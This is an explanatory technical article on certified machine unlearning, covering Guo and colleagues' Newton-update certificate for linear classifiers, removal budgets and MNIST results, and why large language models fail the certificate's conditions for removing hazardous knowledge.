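# Certified data removal and whether it can govern the removal of hazardous knowledge from large language models

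## What does removing data from a trained model mean?

Certified data removal is a mathematical guarantee that, after a developer removes some of a machine-learning model's training data, the model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Researchers first proved it for simple classifiers, with the aim of protecting individuals' privacy. There is now another reason to remove knowledge from a model, because some of what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) learn could help somebody build a biological weapon. Whether a guarantee designed for personal records can help remove weapons knowledge depends on what "removing" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

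### Why deleting the file is not enough

A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how training sets the parameters of a neural network. The algorithm starts by giving every parameter a random value. It draws a few examples from the training data, compares the model's predictions with the right answers, and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and the algorithm nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats these steps with more examples. For a language model, the right answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in the text.

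Each training example's influence is spread across many parameters. An example used at step 1,000 changes the parameters, which changes the gradient at step 1,001, and so on to the end of training. To subtract the example's influence exactly, a developer would need to know how every later step would have gone without it. Training is also random. The algorithm shuffles the data and parallel hardware adds some further randomness, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

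Deleting a record from the training files leaves the trained model unchanged, as the *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) points out. The same report notes that accurate addresses and phone numbers could be recovered from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Even where nobody can extract the text itself, an attacker can often run a membership inference attack, a statistical test that guesses from a model's responses whether a given example was in its training data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) gives this as a reason why deleting the data point alone does not count as unlearning.

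### The retrained model as the standard

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015). Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget both a piece of data and its "lineage", meaning everything a system had computed from it. One motive was privacy, because a model for dosing the drug warfarin had leaked patients' genetic markers. Another was security, because an attacker can corrupt a malware detector by adding fake samples to its training data, and the detector stays corrupted until it forgets them. In a more everyday example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone after he had deleted the search.

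They rewrote the learning algorithm so that it used the data only through a small number of sums. Removing an example then means subtracting its terms from those sums and recomputing the model. For one JavaScript malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method only works for algorithms that can be reduced to such sums, and Bourtoule and colleagues note that no efficient version exists for deep neural networks.

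The law gave data removal much of its urgency. Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. The article does not mention trained models. Machine-learning researchers commonly read it as covering them, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call that reading very much open to debate.

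The standard got a precise form a few years later, in *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. Ginart and colleagues asked what should happen to models already trained on it. They defined a deletion procedure as successful if the model it produces has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. They compared distributions because training is random, so retraining without a given patient's data could produce many different models.

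The forget set is the training examples whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

A model retrained without the removed data is a good standard for judging removal because data that never entered training cannot have influenced the result. Bourtoule and colleagues describe retraining as enough in itself to certify to the data's owner that the data has been removed. Inspecting the parameters cannot establish this, because models trained on the same data may have different parameters, and models trained on different data may end up with the same ones.

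Bringing the parameters close to those of a retrained model is also not enough, because they can still reveal that the removed data was used in training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model in which each training example controls its own weight, which is zero if the example was absent and non-zero if it was present. If a removal method shrinks that weight to a tiny non-zero value, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there.

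Retraining without the deleted data always satisfies the definition, so the remaining problem is how much computation it takes. Ginart and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example, an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset. The algorithm is obviously not private, but it can still support perfect deletion because one can always run it again without the deleted data.

### What retraining a language model costs

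For the largest language models, the only difficulty is the cost. Most developers publish little about how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the development of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The model first went through pretraining, in which it learned to predict text from 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code. This took about 9.5 days on 512 specialised processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, on selected material and on long documents. Fine-tuning then continued the training on example conversations and worked solutions, and after that on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and training strengthened the behaviour that earned a reward.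 The whole process took about 56 days and cost an estimated $2.75 million.

A developer could repeat that for an important enough request, but could hardly do so for every request. The largest models would be much harder to retrain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million and used 246 million processor-hours, roughly 180 times what Olmo 3 needed. By Epoch AI's figures, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so retraining them is becoming harder.

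A developer who retrains a model has to repeat the final training run but already has the recipe, and developing the recipe appears to take most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's final training runs at about $500 million in 2024, out of some $5 billion spent on computing for research and development. Some of the search for a recipe may also have to be repeated, because Ettinger and colleagues had to try several settings in the later stages to find what suited their base model.

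How much training the developer must redo depends on the stage at which the model saw the forget set. If the examples appeared only in fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the saved pretrained model and redo about nine of Olmo's 56 days of training. If they were in the pretraining text, they influenced the parameters on which every later stage was built, so the developer must redo all of it. The next deletion request then requires retraining again, unless the developer handles requests in batches.

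### "Almost indistinguishable", in numbers

Guo and colleagues proposed to relax the standard by a measured amount. Write U for the model that comes out of the removal procedure and R for the retrained model, both of them random. U and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

The set S represents a test, such as whether the model can complete a certain patient's record, and contains all the models that pass it. The two inequalities limit how much more likely the unlearned model can be to pass than the retrained one, and vice versa. Because S can be any set of models, the limit also covers tests that nobody has thought of yet, including tests that read the parameters directly. (ε, δ)-certified removal is a proof that a removal procedure meets this condition.

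How much protection that gives depends almost entirely on ε. In the table, δ is zero. The third column is for a test that a retrained model passes 1% of the time. The last column is for an inspector who has one model and thinks it equally likely to be unlearned or retrained.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Most often the unlearned model can pass | Surest the inspector can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
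| 1 | about 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 0.1, the inspector can do little better than guess, while at ε = 10 the certificate is still formally valid but rules out almost nothing. These are worst-case bounds, so a procedure with a proven ε of 10 may leak far less in practice, but the proof does not show that it does.

The slack δ is roughly the probability that the bound in ε fails. It has to be very small because a developer who retrains properly 99 times in 100, and otherwise returns the original model unchanged, meets the definition with δ = 0.01, even at ε = 0.

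Later definitions also relax what the unlearned model is compared with. Sarmasarkar and colleagues compare it with the output of a reference algorithm, which may be any procedure that runs without the forget set. Plain retraining is the obvious choice, but others are allowed, so a reader of a certificate has to check which reference was used.

The formula comes from differential privacy, an older idea that applies it to training. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of models it produces. When that holds, the removal procedure can be to do nothing, since the example hardly affected the model. Guo and colleagues point out that differential privacy is a stronger condition than removal requires. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and answers by looking up the closest one, is not private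 at all, yet deleting a stored example removes it perfectly. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy, often by a lot.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not satisfy an erasure request, because every example keeps a small, non-zero influence. They are right if the model must exactly match a retrained one, but an (ε, δ) certificate allows a small influence. The size of the forget set is a more awkward problem. The guarantee covers one example, and ε multiplies with the number of examples removed, so ε = 0.1 for one document becomes ε = 100 for a thousand.

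### Four aims under one name

The strictest aim is exact removal, where the unlearned model has the same distribution as the retrained one (ε and δ are both zero). Retraining achieves this, as do schemes that split the data among separate models in advance, so that a deletion requires retraining only one.

Certified approximate removal allows a small ε and δ in exchange for speed. Guo and colleagues achieved this for linear classifiers with a single correction to the parameters and random noise to hide the remaining error. The proof holds only if its mathematical assumptions do. Bogen and colleagues observe that nearly all such methods come from older kinds of machine learning and do not carry over directly to generative AI.

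Much of the work on removing data from neural networks offers no proof that the removal succeeded. A developer might train the model to do worse on the forget set, or train it further on the retain set in the hope that the rest fades, and then test whether this worked. The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of test. Some researchers compare the result with a model actually retrained without the forget set. Others check only whether the model now fails to give the old answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can do well on this second kind of test by refusing every question. A retrained model would often still get such questions partly right.

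Suppressing outputs is different from removing data. To stop a model from showing something, the developer trains it to refuse or puts a filter between the model and the user, but the knowledge may remain in the parameters. Bogen and colleagues think that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

### From a list of records to a subject

As concern grew about the outputs of generative models, researchers began using "unlearning" to mean suppression as well as removal. Safety researchers applied the term to hazardous knowledge, which is information in a model that would materially help someone cause mass harm. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, on which a lower score counts as success. This procedure uses no forget set. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for cases that have one and use other names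 for the rest. Their complaint is fair, but the broader usage is probably too established to reverse.

A patient who leaves the UK Biobank points to particular records that everyone can identify, whereas a government that wants weapons knowledge out of a model names a subject. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "bomb-making" would cover only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry that explains them. Somebody has to decide that as a matter of policy, and even a perfect list of documents would not settle the matter, because the government cares about what the model can do afterwards.

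Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction. A developer can remove a specific paper on designing novel viruses from the training data and retrain the model. But knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule is a pattern that a model may pick up from many documents, most of them harmless, rather than an item in any dataset. Before anyone can certify its removal, someone has to identify those documents.

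## How does the original certificate work?

Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest machine learning models. They also used it on a linear layer on top of a frozen neural network. The developer adds random noise to the loss before training. When asked to remove an example, the developer corrects the parameters with a single calculation, works out how far the result could be from a model retrained without the example, and checks that the noise is large enough to hide that difference. If the noise is too small, the developer retrains.

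Much of the proof deals with worst cases because the guarantee must hold for every possible training set and every example in it.

### A loss with a single lowest point

The main test was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list x of 784 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 depending on the digit. A linear classifier has a list w of weights, one per pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts the digit from the sign of the total, wᵀx.

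Training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖².

Here D is the training set, n is the number of examples in it, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The MNIST test uses logistic regression, where ℓ is log(1 + e^(−y·wᵀx)). This loss is close to zero when the total is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the total moves in the wrong direction. The last term is the regulariser, which penalises large weights. ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the developer chooses λ to set the strength of the penalty.

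The loss ℓ must be convex, so it can't have separate valleys. The regulariser adds at least a fixed amount of upward curvature in every direction, which makes the total loss strongly convex and gives it exactly one lowest point, w*.

Because the training loss has a single lowest point, training ends at the same weights regardless of where it starts or the order of the examples. "The retrained model" therefore refers to one specific set of weights. The gradient is zero only at the lowest point, so a developer can check whether a candidate is the retrained model by computing the gradient on the retain set, without retraining.

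### The Newton update

Suppose the developer has to remove the last example, number n, and call the retain set D′. At w* the gradient over the whole training set is zero, because the pulls of all the examples and the regulariser cancel out. Without example n they no longer cancel. The gradient on D′ is now −Δ, where Δ was the removed example's share:

Δ = λw* + ∇ℓₙ(w*).

The second term is the gradient of that example's own loss, and the first is its share of the regulariser. The Newton update then moves the weights to

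w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

H is the Hessian of the loss on D′ at w*, a 784 by 784 table of second derivatives that describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In one dimension, dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance to the minimum, and multiplying by H⁻¹ does the same in all 784 dimensions. Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the influence function of the example. It estimates how far that example had moved the weights.

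For example, a model with a single weight, trained without a regulariser to minimise squared error on the numbers 1, 2 and 9, learns their mean, w* = 4. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the curvature from the other two examples is 1 + 1 = 2. The update that removes the 9 gives 4 + (−5)/2 = 1.5, which is the mean of 1 and 2.

One Newton step gives the exact answer for least squares. The step approximates the loss by a quadratic with the curvature at w*, and the squared-error loss is already a quadratic, with the same curvature everywhere. Removal is therefore exact, with ε = 0, and the developer doesn't need to add noise.

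This assumes that training reached the minimum. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports that some error remained after the Newton step even when training was long. Guo and colleagues note that their theorem can cover approximate training with a small extra error term.

In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss depends on how confidently the model classifies each example, so it changes as the weights move. The Newton step therefore lands near the minimum of the loss but usually not exactly on it.

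### How far the step can miss

To measure the miss, Guo and colleagues use the gradient on the retain set at the new weights, ∇L(w⁻; D′), which they call the gradient residual. They prove that its length is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n−1)).

C is the largest gradient any single example's loss can have. If the total wᵀx changes by some amount, the second derivative of ℓ changes by at most γ times that amount. The theorem also requires every input to have length at most 1, which the developer can arrange by rescaling the images.

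If the Hessian stayed constant, the step would reach the exact minimum, so the residual comes entirely from the change in the Hessian along the step. Each of the n−1 remaining examples can add at most γ times the length of the step to that change. Multiplying the change by the step gives a residual of at most γ(n−1) times the square of the step's length.

The last task is to bound the length of the step. The weights w* are no longer than C/λ, so the regulariser contributes at most C to the length of Δ. The loss gradient also contributes at most C, so Δ is no longer than 2C. The regulariser alone guarantees a curvature of at least λ(n−1), so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n−1)). Squaring this and multiplying by γ(n−1) gives the bound.

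The bound shrinks with more data, because each example then matters less. It is inversely proportional to λ², so weakening the regularisation by dividing λ by ten makes the bound a hundred times larger.

### Why a small miss still needs noise

Without noise, retraining always produces the same weights. Anyone who has the retain set can compute the gradient at the weights the developer released, and a nonzero gradient, however small, proves that the developer didn't retrain. If the set S in the formal definition contains only the retrained model, retraining produces a model in S with probability 1 and the Newton update does so with probability 0, so no value of ε is large enough. The direction of the gradient may also reveal something about the removed example.

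The same problem arose in the linear model where each training example controls its own weight. The Newton update would get that case right, because once the example is removed, only the regulariser acts on its weight, and the regulariser is quadratic. For logistic regression on ordinary data, though, the update leaves a trace of the removed example.

The remedy comes from research on differential privacy. Before training, the developer draws a list b of random numbers, one for each weight, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer keeps b secret and adds bᵀw to the loss. This tilts the bowl-shaped loss in a random direction and moves its lowest point.

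With the tilt, an honestly retrained model satisfies

∇L(w; D′) + b = 0,

whereas the Newton update leaves a residual u:

∇L(w⁻; D′) + b = u.

Moving u to the other side gives ∇L(w⁻; D′) + (b − u) = 0. The unlearned model is therefore exactly the model that retraining would have produced if the noise had been b − u instead of b. An inspector with the weights and the retain set can calculate b − u, but can't tell whether it is an ordinary noise draw or one shifted by the residual. When u is small compared with σ, the value is almost equally likely in either case.

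ε and δ measure that "almost". Write ε′ for an upper bound on the length of u. With Gaussian noise, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds if

σ = cε′/ε and δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2).

The developer picks c to get the desired δ, and a smaller δ requires more noise. Drawing the noise from a distribution whose density falls off as e^(−ε‖b‖/ε′) makes δ zero, but the noise vector is then longer. With 784 weights, its average length is 784ε′/ε, compared with a typical length of about 123ε′/ε for Gaussian noise with δ = 0.0001. The MNIST experiments used Gaussian noise.

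The noise must be added before training, so a developer who has already trained an ordinary classifier would have to train again to get this certificate. The standard of comparison also changes slightly, from ordinary retraining to retraining with noise, which produces a little less accurate model. Some later methods add the noise directly to the weights after the update.

### The removal budget

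In practice the developer fixes σ, ε and δ first, and the formula then gives the largest residual the noise can hide:

σε/c, with c = √(2 log(1.5/δ)).

Guo and colleagues call this the removal budget. Each removal uses up some of it, because its residual remains when the next request arrives. In the worst case, the residuals all point in the same direction, so their lengths add up.

The developer therefore keeps a running total, β, which starts at zero. For every request, the developer computes the Newton update, bounds the residual it would add, and adds that bound to β. If β is still within σε/c, the developer applies the update. If not, the developer discards the update, retrains from scratch on the remaining data with fresh noise, and resets β to zero.

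The certificate guarantees that the model is always (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one trained without any of the removed examples, so ε doesn't grow as removal requests come in. To maintain this guarantee, the developer has to retrain the model periodically.

Removing examples in batches saves computation because each batch needs only one Hessian, but it can use up the budget faster. The developer measures the curvature only once and then takes a longer step, so the worst-case residual grows with the square of the batch size. Removing ten examples together can use as much of the budget as removing a hundred one at a time.

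### Threes and eights

The MNIST training data contains about 12,000 images of 3s and 8s. With λ = 0.001, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, and the removal budget is 10 × 1/4.4, or about 2.3.

For logistic regression C is 1, and Guo and colleagues use γ = 1/4. The worst-case bound on the residual is

(4 × 0.25 × 1²) / (0.001² × 12,000) ≈ 83.

A single removal would use about 36 times the budget. Under this bound, the developer would have to retrain at every request, so the certificate would save nothing. A smaller γ would not fix this, because the smallest mathematically valid value, a little under 0.1, would still give a bound of about 32.

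What makes the method usable is a second bound, which the developer calculates from the actual data:

γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖.

X is the table of all the retained images, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any list of weights. The worst-case proof assumes that the step is as long as possible and affects every image as much as possible. The developer instead measures the step's length, ‖H⁻¹Δ‖, and its effect on the model's totals for the retained images, ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖. The result is still a proven upper limit, and on MNIST it was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case limit.

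In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) repeated the experiment with these settings. The classifier was 95.4% accurate and handled an average of 132 removals before it had to be retrained. Dividing the budget by 132 gives about 0.017 per removal, nearly 5,000 times less than the worst case. Even this is an overestimate, since Guo and colleagues found that the true residual was far smaller than the data-dependent bound. Proving a tighter bound would allow more removals with the same noise.

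The developer has to trade accuracy against the number of removals. These are the results of Marchant and colleagues at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001:

| λ | Accuracy, σ = 1 | Removals before retraining, σ = 1 | Accuracy, σ = 10 | Removals before retraining, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.6 | 91.9% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.8 | 93.2% | 9.3 |
| 0.001 | 95.8% | 16 | 95.4% | 132 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 92.6% | 1,640 |

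Stronger regularisation shortens the Newton step, so each removal leaves a smaller error. It also makes the loss steeper around its minimum, so the same noise moves the minimum less. This is why accuracy at σ = 10 first rises with λ. At λ = 0.01, the penalty keeps the weights so small that accuracy falls at both noise levels.

The most accurate classifier in the table could handle about six removals. Raising that to 132, about 1% of the training set, increases the share of digits the classifier gets wrong from 3.2% to 4.6%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people ask for deletion.

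Guo and colleagues report that a removal takes 0.04 seconds and training takes 15.6 seconds. At those speeds, a developer could handle 133 requests in about 21 seconds, with 132 removals and one retraining. Retraining for every request would take about 35 minutes.

Part of the saving comes from the fact that the developer can build the Hessian in advance, when training the model. This takes time proportional to d²n, where d is the number of weights. The main job at removal time is inverting the Hessian, which takes time proportional to d³ and is easy with 784 weights.

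### The examples that cost most

Removing some images changes the model more than removing others. Guo and colleagues ranked the training images by the length of their Newton update, which is how far the removal moves the weights. The ten with the longest updates were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten with the shortest looked like typical digits. The model hardly changes when the removed image closely resembles a thousand others. An odd image has no close substitutes in the training data, and the model tends to memorise its details.

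The data-dependent bound contains the step twice, so the amount of the budget that a removal uses grows roughly with the square of the step's size. Removing an example with ten times the usual influence uses about a hundred times as much of the budget as usual.

Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this. The attacker controls a few users, who contribute images slightly altered to have a large influence and then ask the developer to delete them. At the settings above, 20 altered images in the whole training set reduced the number of removals before retraining from 132 to about 8. The attacker didn't need to see the real training data, because similar images worked just as well. With no limit on the alterations, the number fell to 3.5, but the images were no longer recognisable as digits.

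The attack didn't change the classifier's accuracy, and the certificate still holds because the developer retrains without the removed data whenever the budget runs out. But the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens, so a hostile user can force enough retraining to eliminate most of the time saved.

### One step or several

A developer who wants more removals from the same budget can take more Newton steps. Each extra step starts closer to the minimum of the loss, where the quadratic approximation is better. According to *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), the error after K steps is of the order (m/n)^(2^K) when the developer removes m examples out of n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one example in 12,000, a second step would reduce the error from around one in 10⁸ to around one in 10¹⁶, up to constants. The paper's method takes only one step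 per release because one is enough for its guarantees.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead repeats the step until the residual is below a fixed tolerance. It finds each step with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the answer gradually and never inverts the Hessian.

The extra steps may be necessary for models with many more weights than the MNIST classifier, which has about 15 training images per weight. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied linear models in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. They concluded that one Newton step is not enough for these models, even to remove a single example. The noise needed to hide the step's error was so large that it damaged the rest of the model, and a second step fixed this.

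*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) finds, by contrast, that one step is enough under a different definition of indistinguishability. The choice of noise probably explains much of the difference. Zou and colleagues use noise whose length grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the length of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of that number.

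## Which conditions of the certificate does a large language model fail?

A large language model fails almost every condition in the proof by Guo and colleagues, and several of these failures would each void the certificate. Researchers have since relaxed some of the conditions, but mostly for convex models.

| Condition | What the proof uses it for | What a language model has | Relaxed for convex models? |
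|---|---|---|---|
| A convex loss with one minimum | It makes the retrained model one definite set of weights and lets the developer invert the Hessian | Many minima, and directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards | No |
| Training that reaches the minimum | The developer can work out the correction from the removed example's gradient | Training that stops when the budget runs out | Partly |
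| Known limits on the gradients and on how fast the Hessian changes | They limit the Newton step's error, which sets the noise | No useful proven limits | Partly |
| A single known loss | The developer can compute its gradient and Hessian | Several stages of training with different losses | No |
| Noise added before training | It hides the remaining error | Usually no such noise | Yes |
| Access to the retain set | The Hessian depends on it | The original developer may have it, but others rarely do | Partly |
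| A small forget set | It keeps the Newton step short | A subject spread over an unknown number of documents | Partly |

The Newton update would also be impossible to compute for a model of this size, even if the proof applied.

### Many minima instead of one

Even a network with only two weights fails the convexity condition. If the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained to output 1 for an input of 1, half its squared error is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is zero for any pair of weights whose product is 1, such as (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Halfway between those two pairs, at (0, 0), the loss is ½, but a convex loss can't rise between two minima.

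Adding a regulariser doesn't fix this. With a penalty of 0.05(w₁² + w₂²), two minima remain, at about (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), and they give identical predictions. A large network has a vast number of equivalent minima, because swapping two of its internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

This breaks the proof in three places. First, retraining can end in different minima, so "the retrained model" no longer means one set of weights. Second, the Newton update may not exist. Without the penalty, the curvature at (1, 1) is zero along the valley of perfect solutions, so computing the update would require dividing by zero. Third, where the curvature is negative, as in one direction at (0, 0), the Newton step goes uphill.

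The argument about noise also fails, because it assumes that the loss has a single minimum. Under that assumption, the unlearned model is exactly what retraining would have produced with slightly different noise. A large language model's loss has several minima, so retraining with that noise might have ended in a different minimum from the unlearned model's.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that convex certificates scale poorly to deep networks for this reason. Guo and colleagues had already said that their method doesn't support non-convex losses. They suggested studying the loss near the trained model to show that removing an example doesn't push the model out of its valley. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* takes up the same idea. Its proof should extend to non-convex losses, perhaps with a smaller forget set, if the minimum after removal stays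 in the same valley and the loss is strongly convex there. Nobody has verified this for transformers, the networks used in today's language models.

A certificate that compared the unlearned model with the nearest local minimum of the loss would be weaker than it sounds, because training from scratch could end at a different minimum. The forget set may also have helped determine which minimum the original training reached.

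### Training that stops early, on several losses

The developer of a linear classifier can tell from the removed example alone which way to correct the weights, because the gradients of all the training examples cancel out at the minimum. Language model training usually passes over most of the pretraining text about once and stops when the planned computation is used up, so the gradients don't cancel. A Newton step on the retain set would then both undo the removed document's influence and continue the unfinished training. Retraining without the document would also stop before reaching a minimum, so looking for weights with zero gradient wouldn't find the retrained model.

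The theorem can include a small gradient left over from training as an extra error term, but the developer has to prove how small it is. Some later methods only require training to end within a known distance of the minimum. Other methods still start from the exact minimum, which nobody can find for a language model.

A language model also goes through several training stages, each with its own loss, and the data in a later stage can depend on the data in an earlier one. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. If a document had been missing from pretraining, the model would have made different attempts, which would have changed part of the later training data. The definition of removal assumes that the retain set is everything except the forget set, but here some of the retained data depends on the forget set. The convex certificates don't address this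 because they all deal with one loss on a fixed list of examples.

### Constants that nobody has worked out

For logistic regression, bounds on the gradients and on how fast the Hessian changes are easy to calculate. In the two-weight network, the gradient with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, which grows without bound as w₂ grows. A deep network also multiplies weights together, across many layers. The developer can restrict the weights to a fixed range, but any bound that holds over the whole range is likely to be enormous.

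*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless extended the Newton-style certificate to deep networks and to several removals in a row. But *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) points out that the method adds noise only to the final model, so it gives no guarantee for each request along the way.

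An extension of this kind has to deal with flat directions and negative curvature. A common remedy is to add a constant τ to the curvature in every direction, large enough to make all of it positive. Suppose the retrained weights are a minimum of the loss on the retain set, at distance r from the current weights. Let μ be the lowest curvature at the current weights, which may be negative, and let M be the most the Hessian can change per unit of distance. The Newton step then misses the retrained weights by at most

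r(τ + Mr/2) / (τ + μ).

For a strongly convex loss, τ can be zero, and the bound becomes Mr²/(2μ), which is tiny when r is small because r is squared. When τ has to be large, the bound is close to r. The step then hardly moves the weights, and the noise has to hide nearly the whole distance between the old model and the retrained one. To choose how much noise to add, the developer needs proven values for r, M and μ.

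Because a large language model has so many weights, a loose bound on the removal step's error requires a great deal of noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the error bound. Across 7 billion weights, the length of the noise vector is about 370,000 times the bound. To keep the noise down to 1% of the length of the weight vector, the developer would have to prove that the step's error is less than one part in 37 million of that length.

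For linear models, there has been progress on the distance r. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove that with an ordinary squared penalty of strength μ,

r ≤ (share of the data removed) × π/μ,

where π measures roughly how badly the retrained model predicts the removed examples. If it predicts them well, the weights hardly need to move. If the removed examples contained something that the model couldn't learn elsewhere, the weights may have to move a long way. The guarantee is therefore cheapest where removal changes the model least, which is unhelpful to someone who wants a model to lose an ability. Doikov and Koloskova's method still works when the distance is large, but it needs more Newton steps, and the proof only covers linear models.

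### A Hessian too large to use

The MNIST classifier has 784 weights, so its Hessian has 784² = 614,656 entries. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up 98 million terabytes at two bytes each.

The Newton update is supposed to save the developer from retraining, but for a model with 7 billion weights, inverting the Hessian once would take over a million times as much computation as retraining. The inversion would take roughly 7 billion cubed, or 3.4 × 10²⁹, operations. Training the same model on 5.5 trillion tokens, the number used to pretrain Olmo 3, takes about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token.

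The developer can avoid building the Hessian matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time. But computing each product exactly requires a pass through the whole retain set. If the model was pretrained in about one pass over its text, this takes at least as much computation as pretraining. Estimating the product from a sample of the text takes much less computation, but the developer then has to bound the sampling error as well.

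Another method, by Qiao and colleagues (2025), stores statistics for every training record in advance, so deleting one only requires adding a list of numbers to the weights. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 5.5 trillion tokens make 5.5 billion documents. Storing one number per weight for each document would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ numbers, nearly as many as in the Hessian.

Jia and colleagues (2024) used second-order information for unlearning in large language models. Their method, SOUL, keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, which has one entry per weight. They tested it experimentally but did not prove a certificate.

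The size of the Hessian also affects whether data can be removed without access to the retain set. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) lets the developer keep a summary of the training data, such as the Hessian, and use it for later removals in place of the data. For the MNIST classifier this saves space, since 614,656 numbers replace about 9.4 million pixels. For the language model, the summary would have about nine million times as many entries as the text has tokens, so whoever removes the data would need the text itself. A company that has downloaded somebody else's model usually doesn't have that text.

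### Gradient steps, with noise at the end

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) does not use the Hessian. After each deletion, the developer starts from the current weights, takes a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps on the remaining data, and adds Gaussian noise to the published copy. Training needs no added noise. The published model is compared with a retrained model that has the same noise added.

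The proof uses strong convexity twice. First, strong convexity guarantees that deleting one of n examples moves the minimum by at most 2C/(μn), where C is the largest gradient of any example and μ is the lowest curvature of the average loss. Second, it guarantees that every gradient step shrinks the distance between the weights and the minimum by a fixed factor. If the highest curvature is nine times the lowest, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so about 11% of the original distance is left after ten steps.

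Errors from earlier deletions shrink with each later request. After those ten steps, the distance from the weights to the new minimum is at most about 12% of the farthest that one deletion can move the minimum, however many requests came before. With the Newton update of Guo and colleagues, the errors add up until the developer has to retrain.

Taking full gradient steps on the retain set can handle a long series of deletion requests for a small convex model. For a language model, each step requires a full pass through the retain set, so ten steps would take about as much compute as ten pretraining runs. The proof would not apply anyway, because deleting one document might lead training to a different local minimum, and nobody can bound its distance from the original one.

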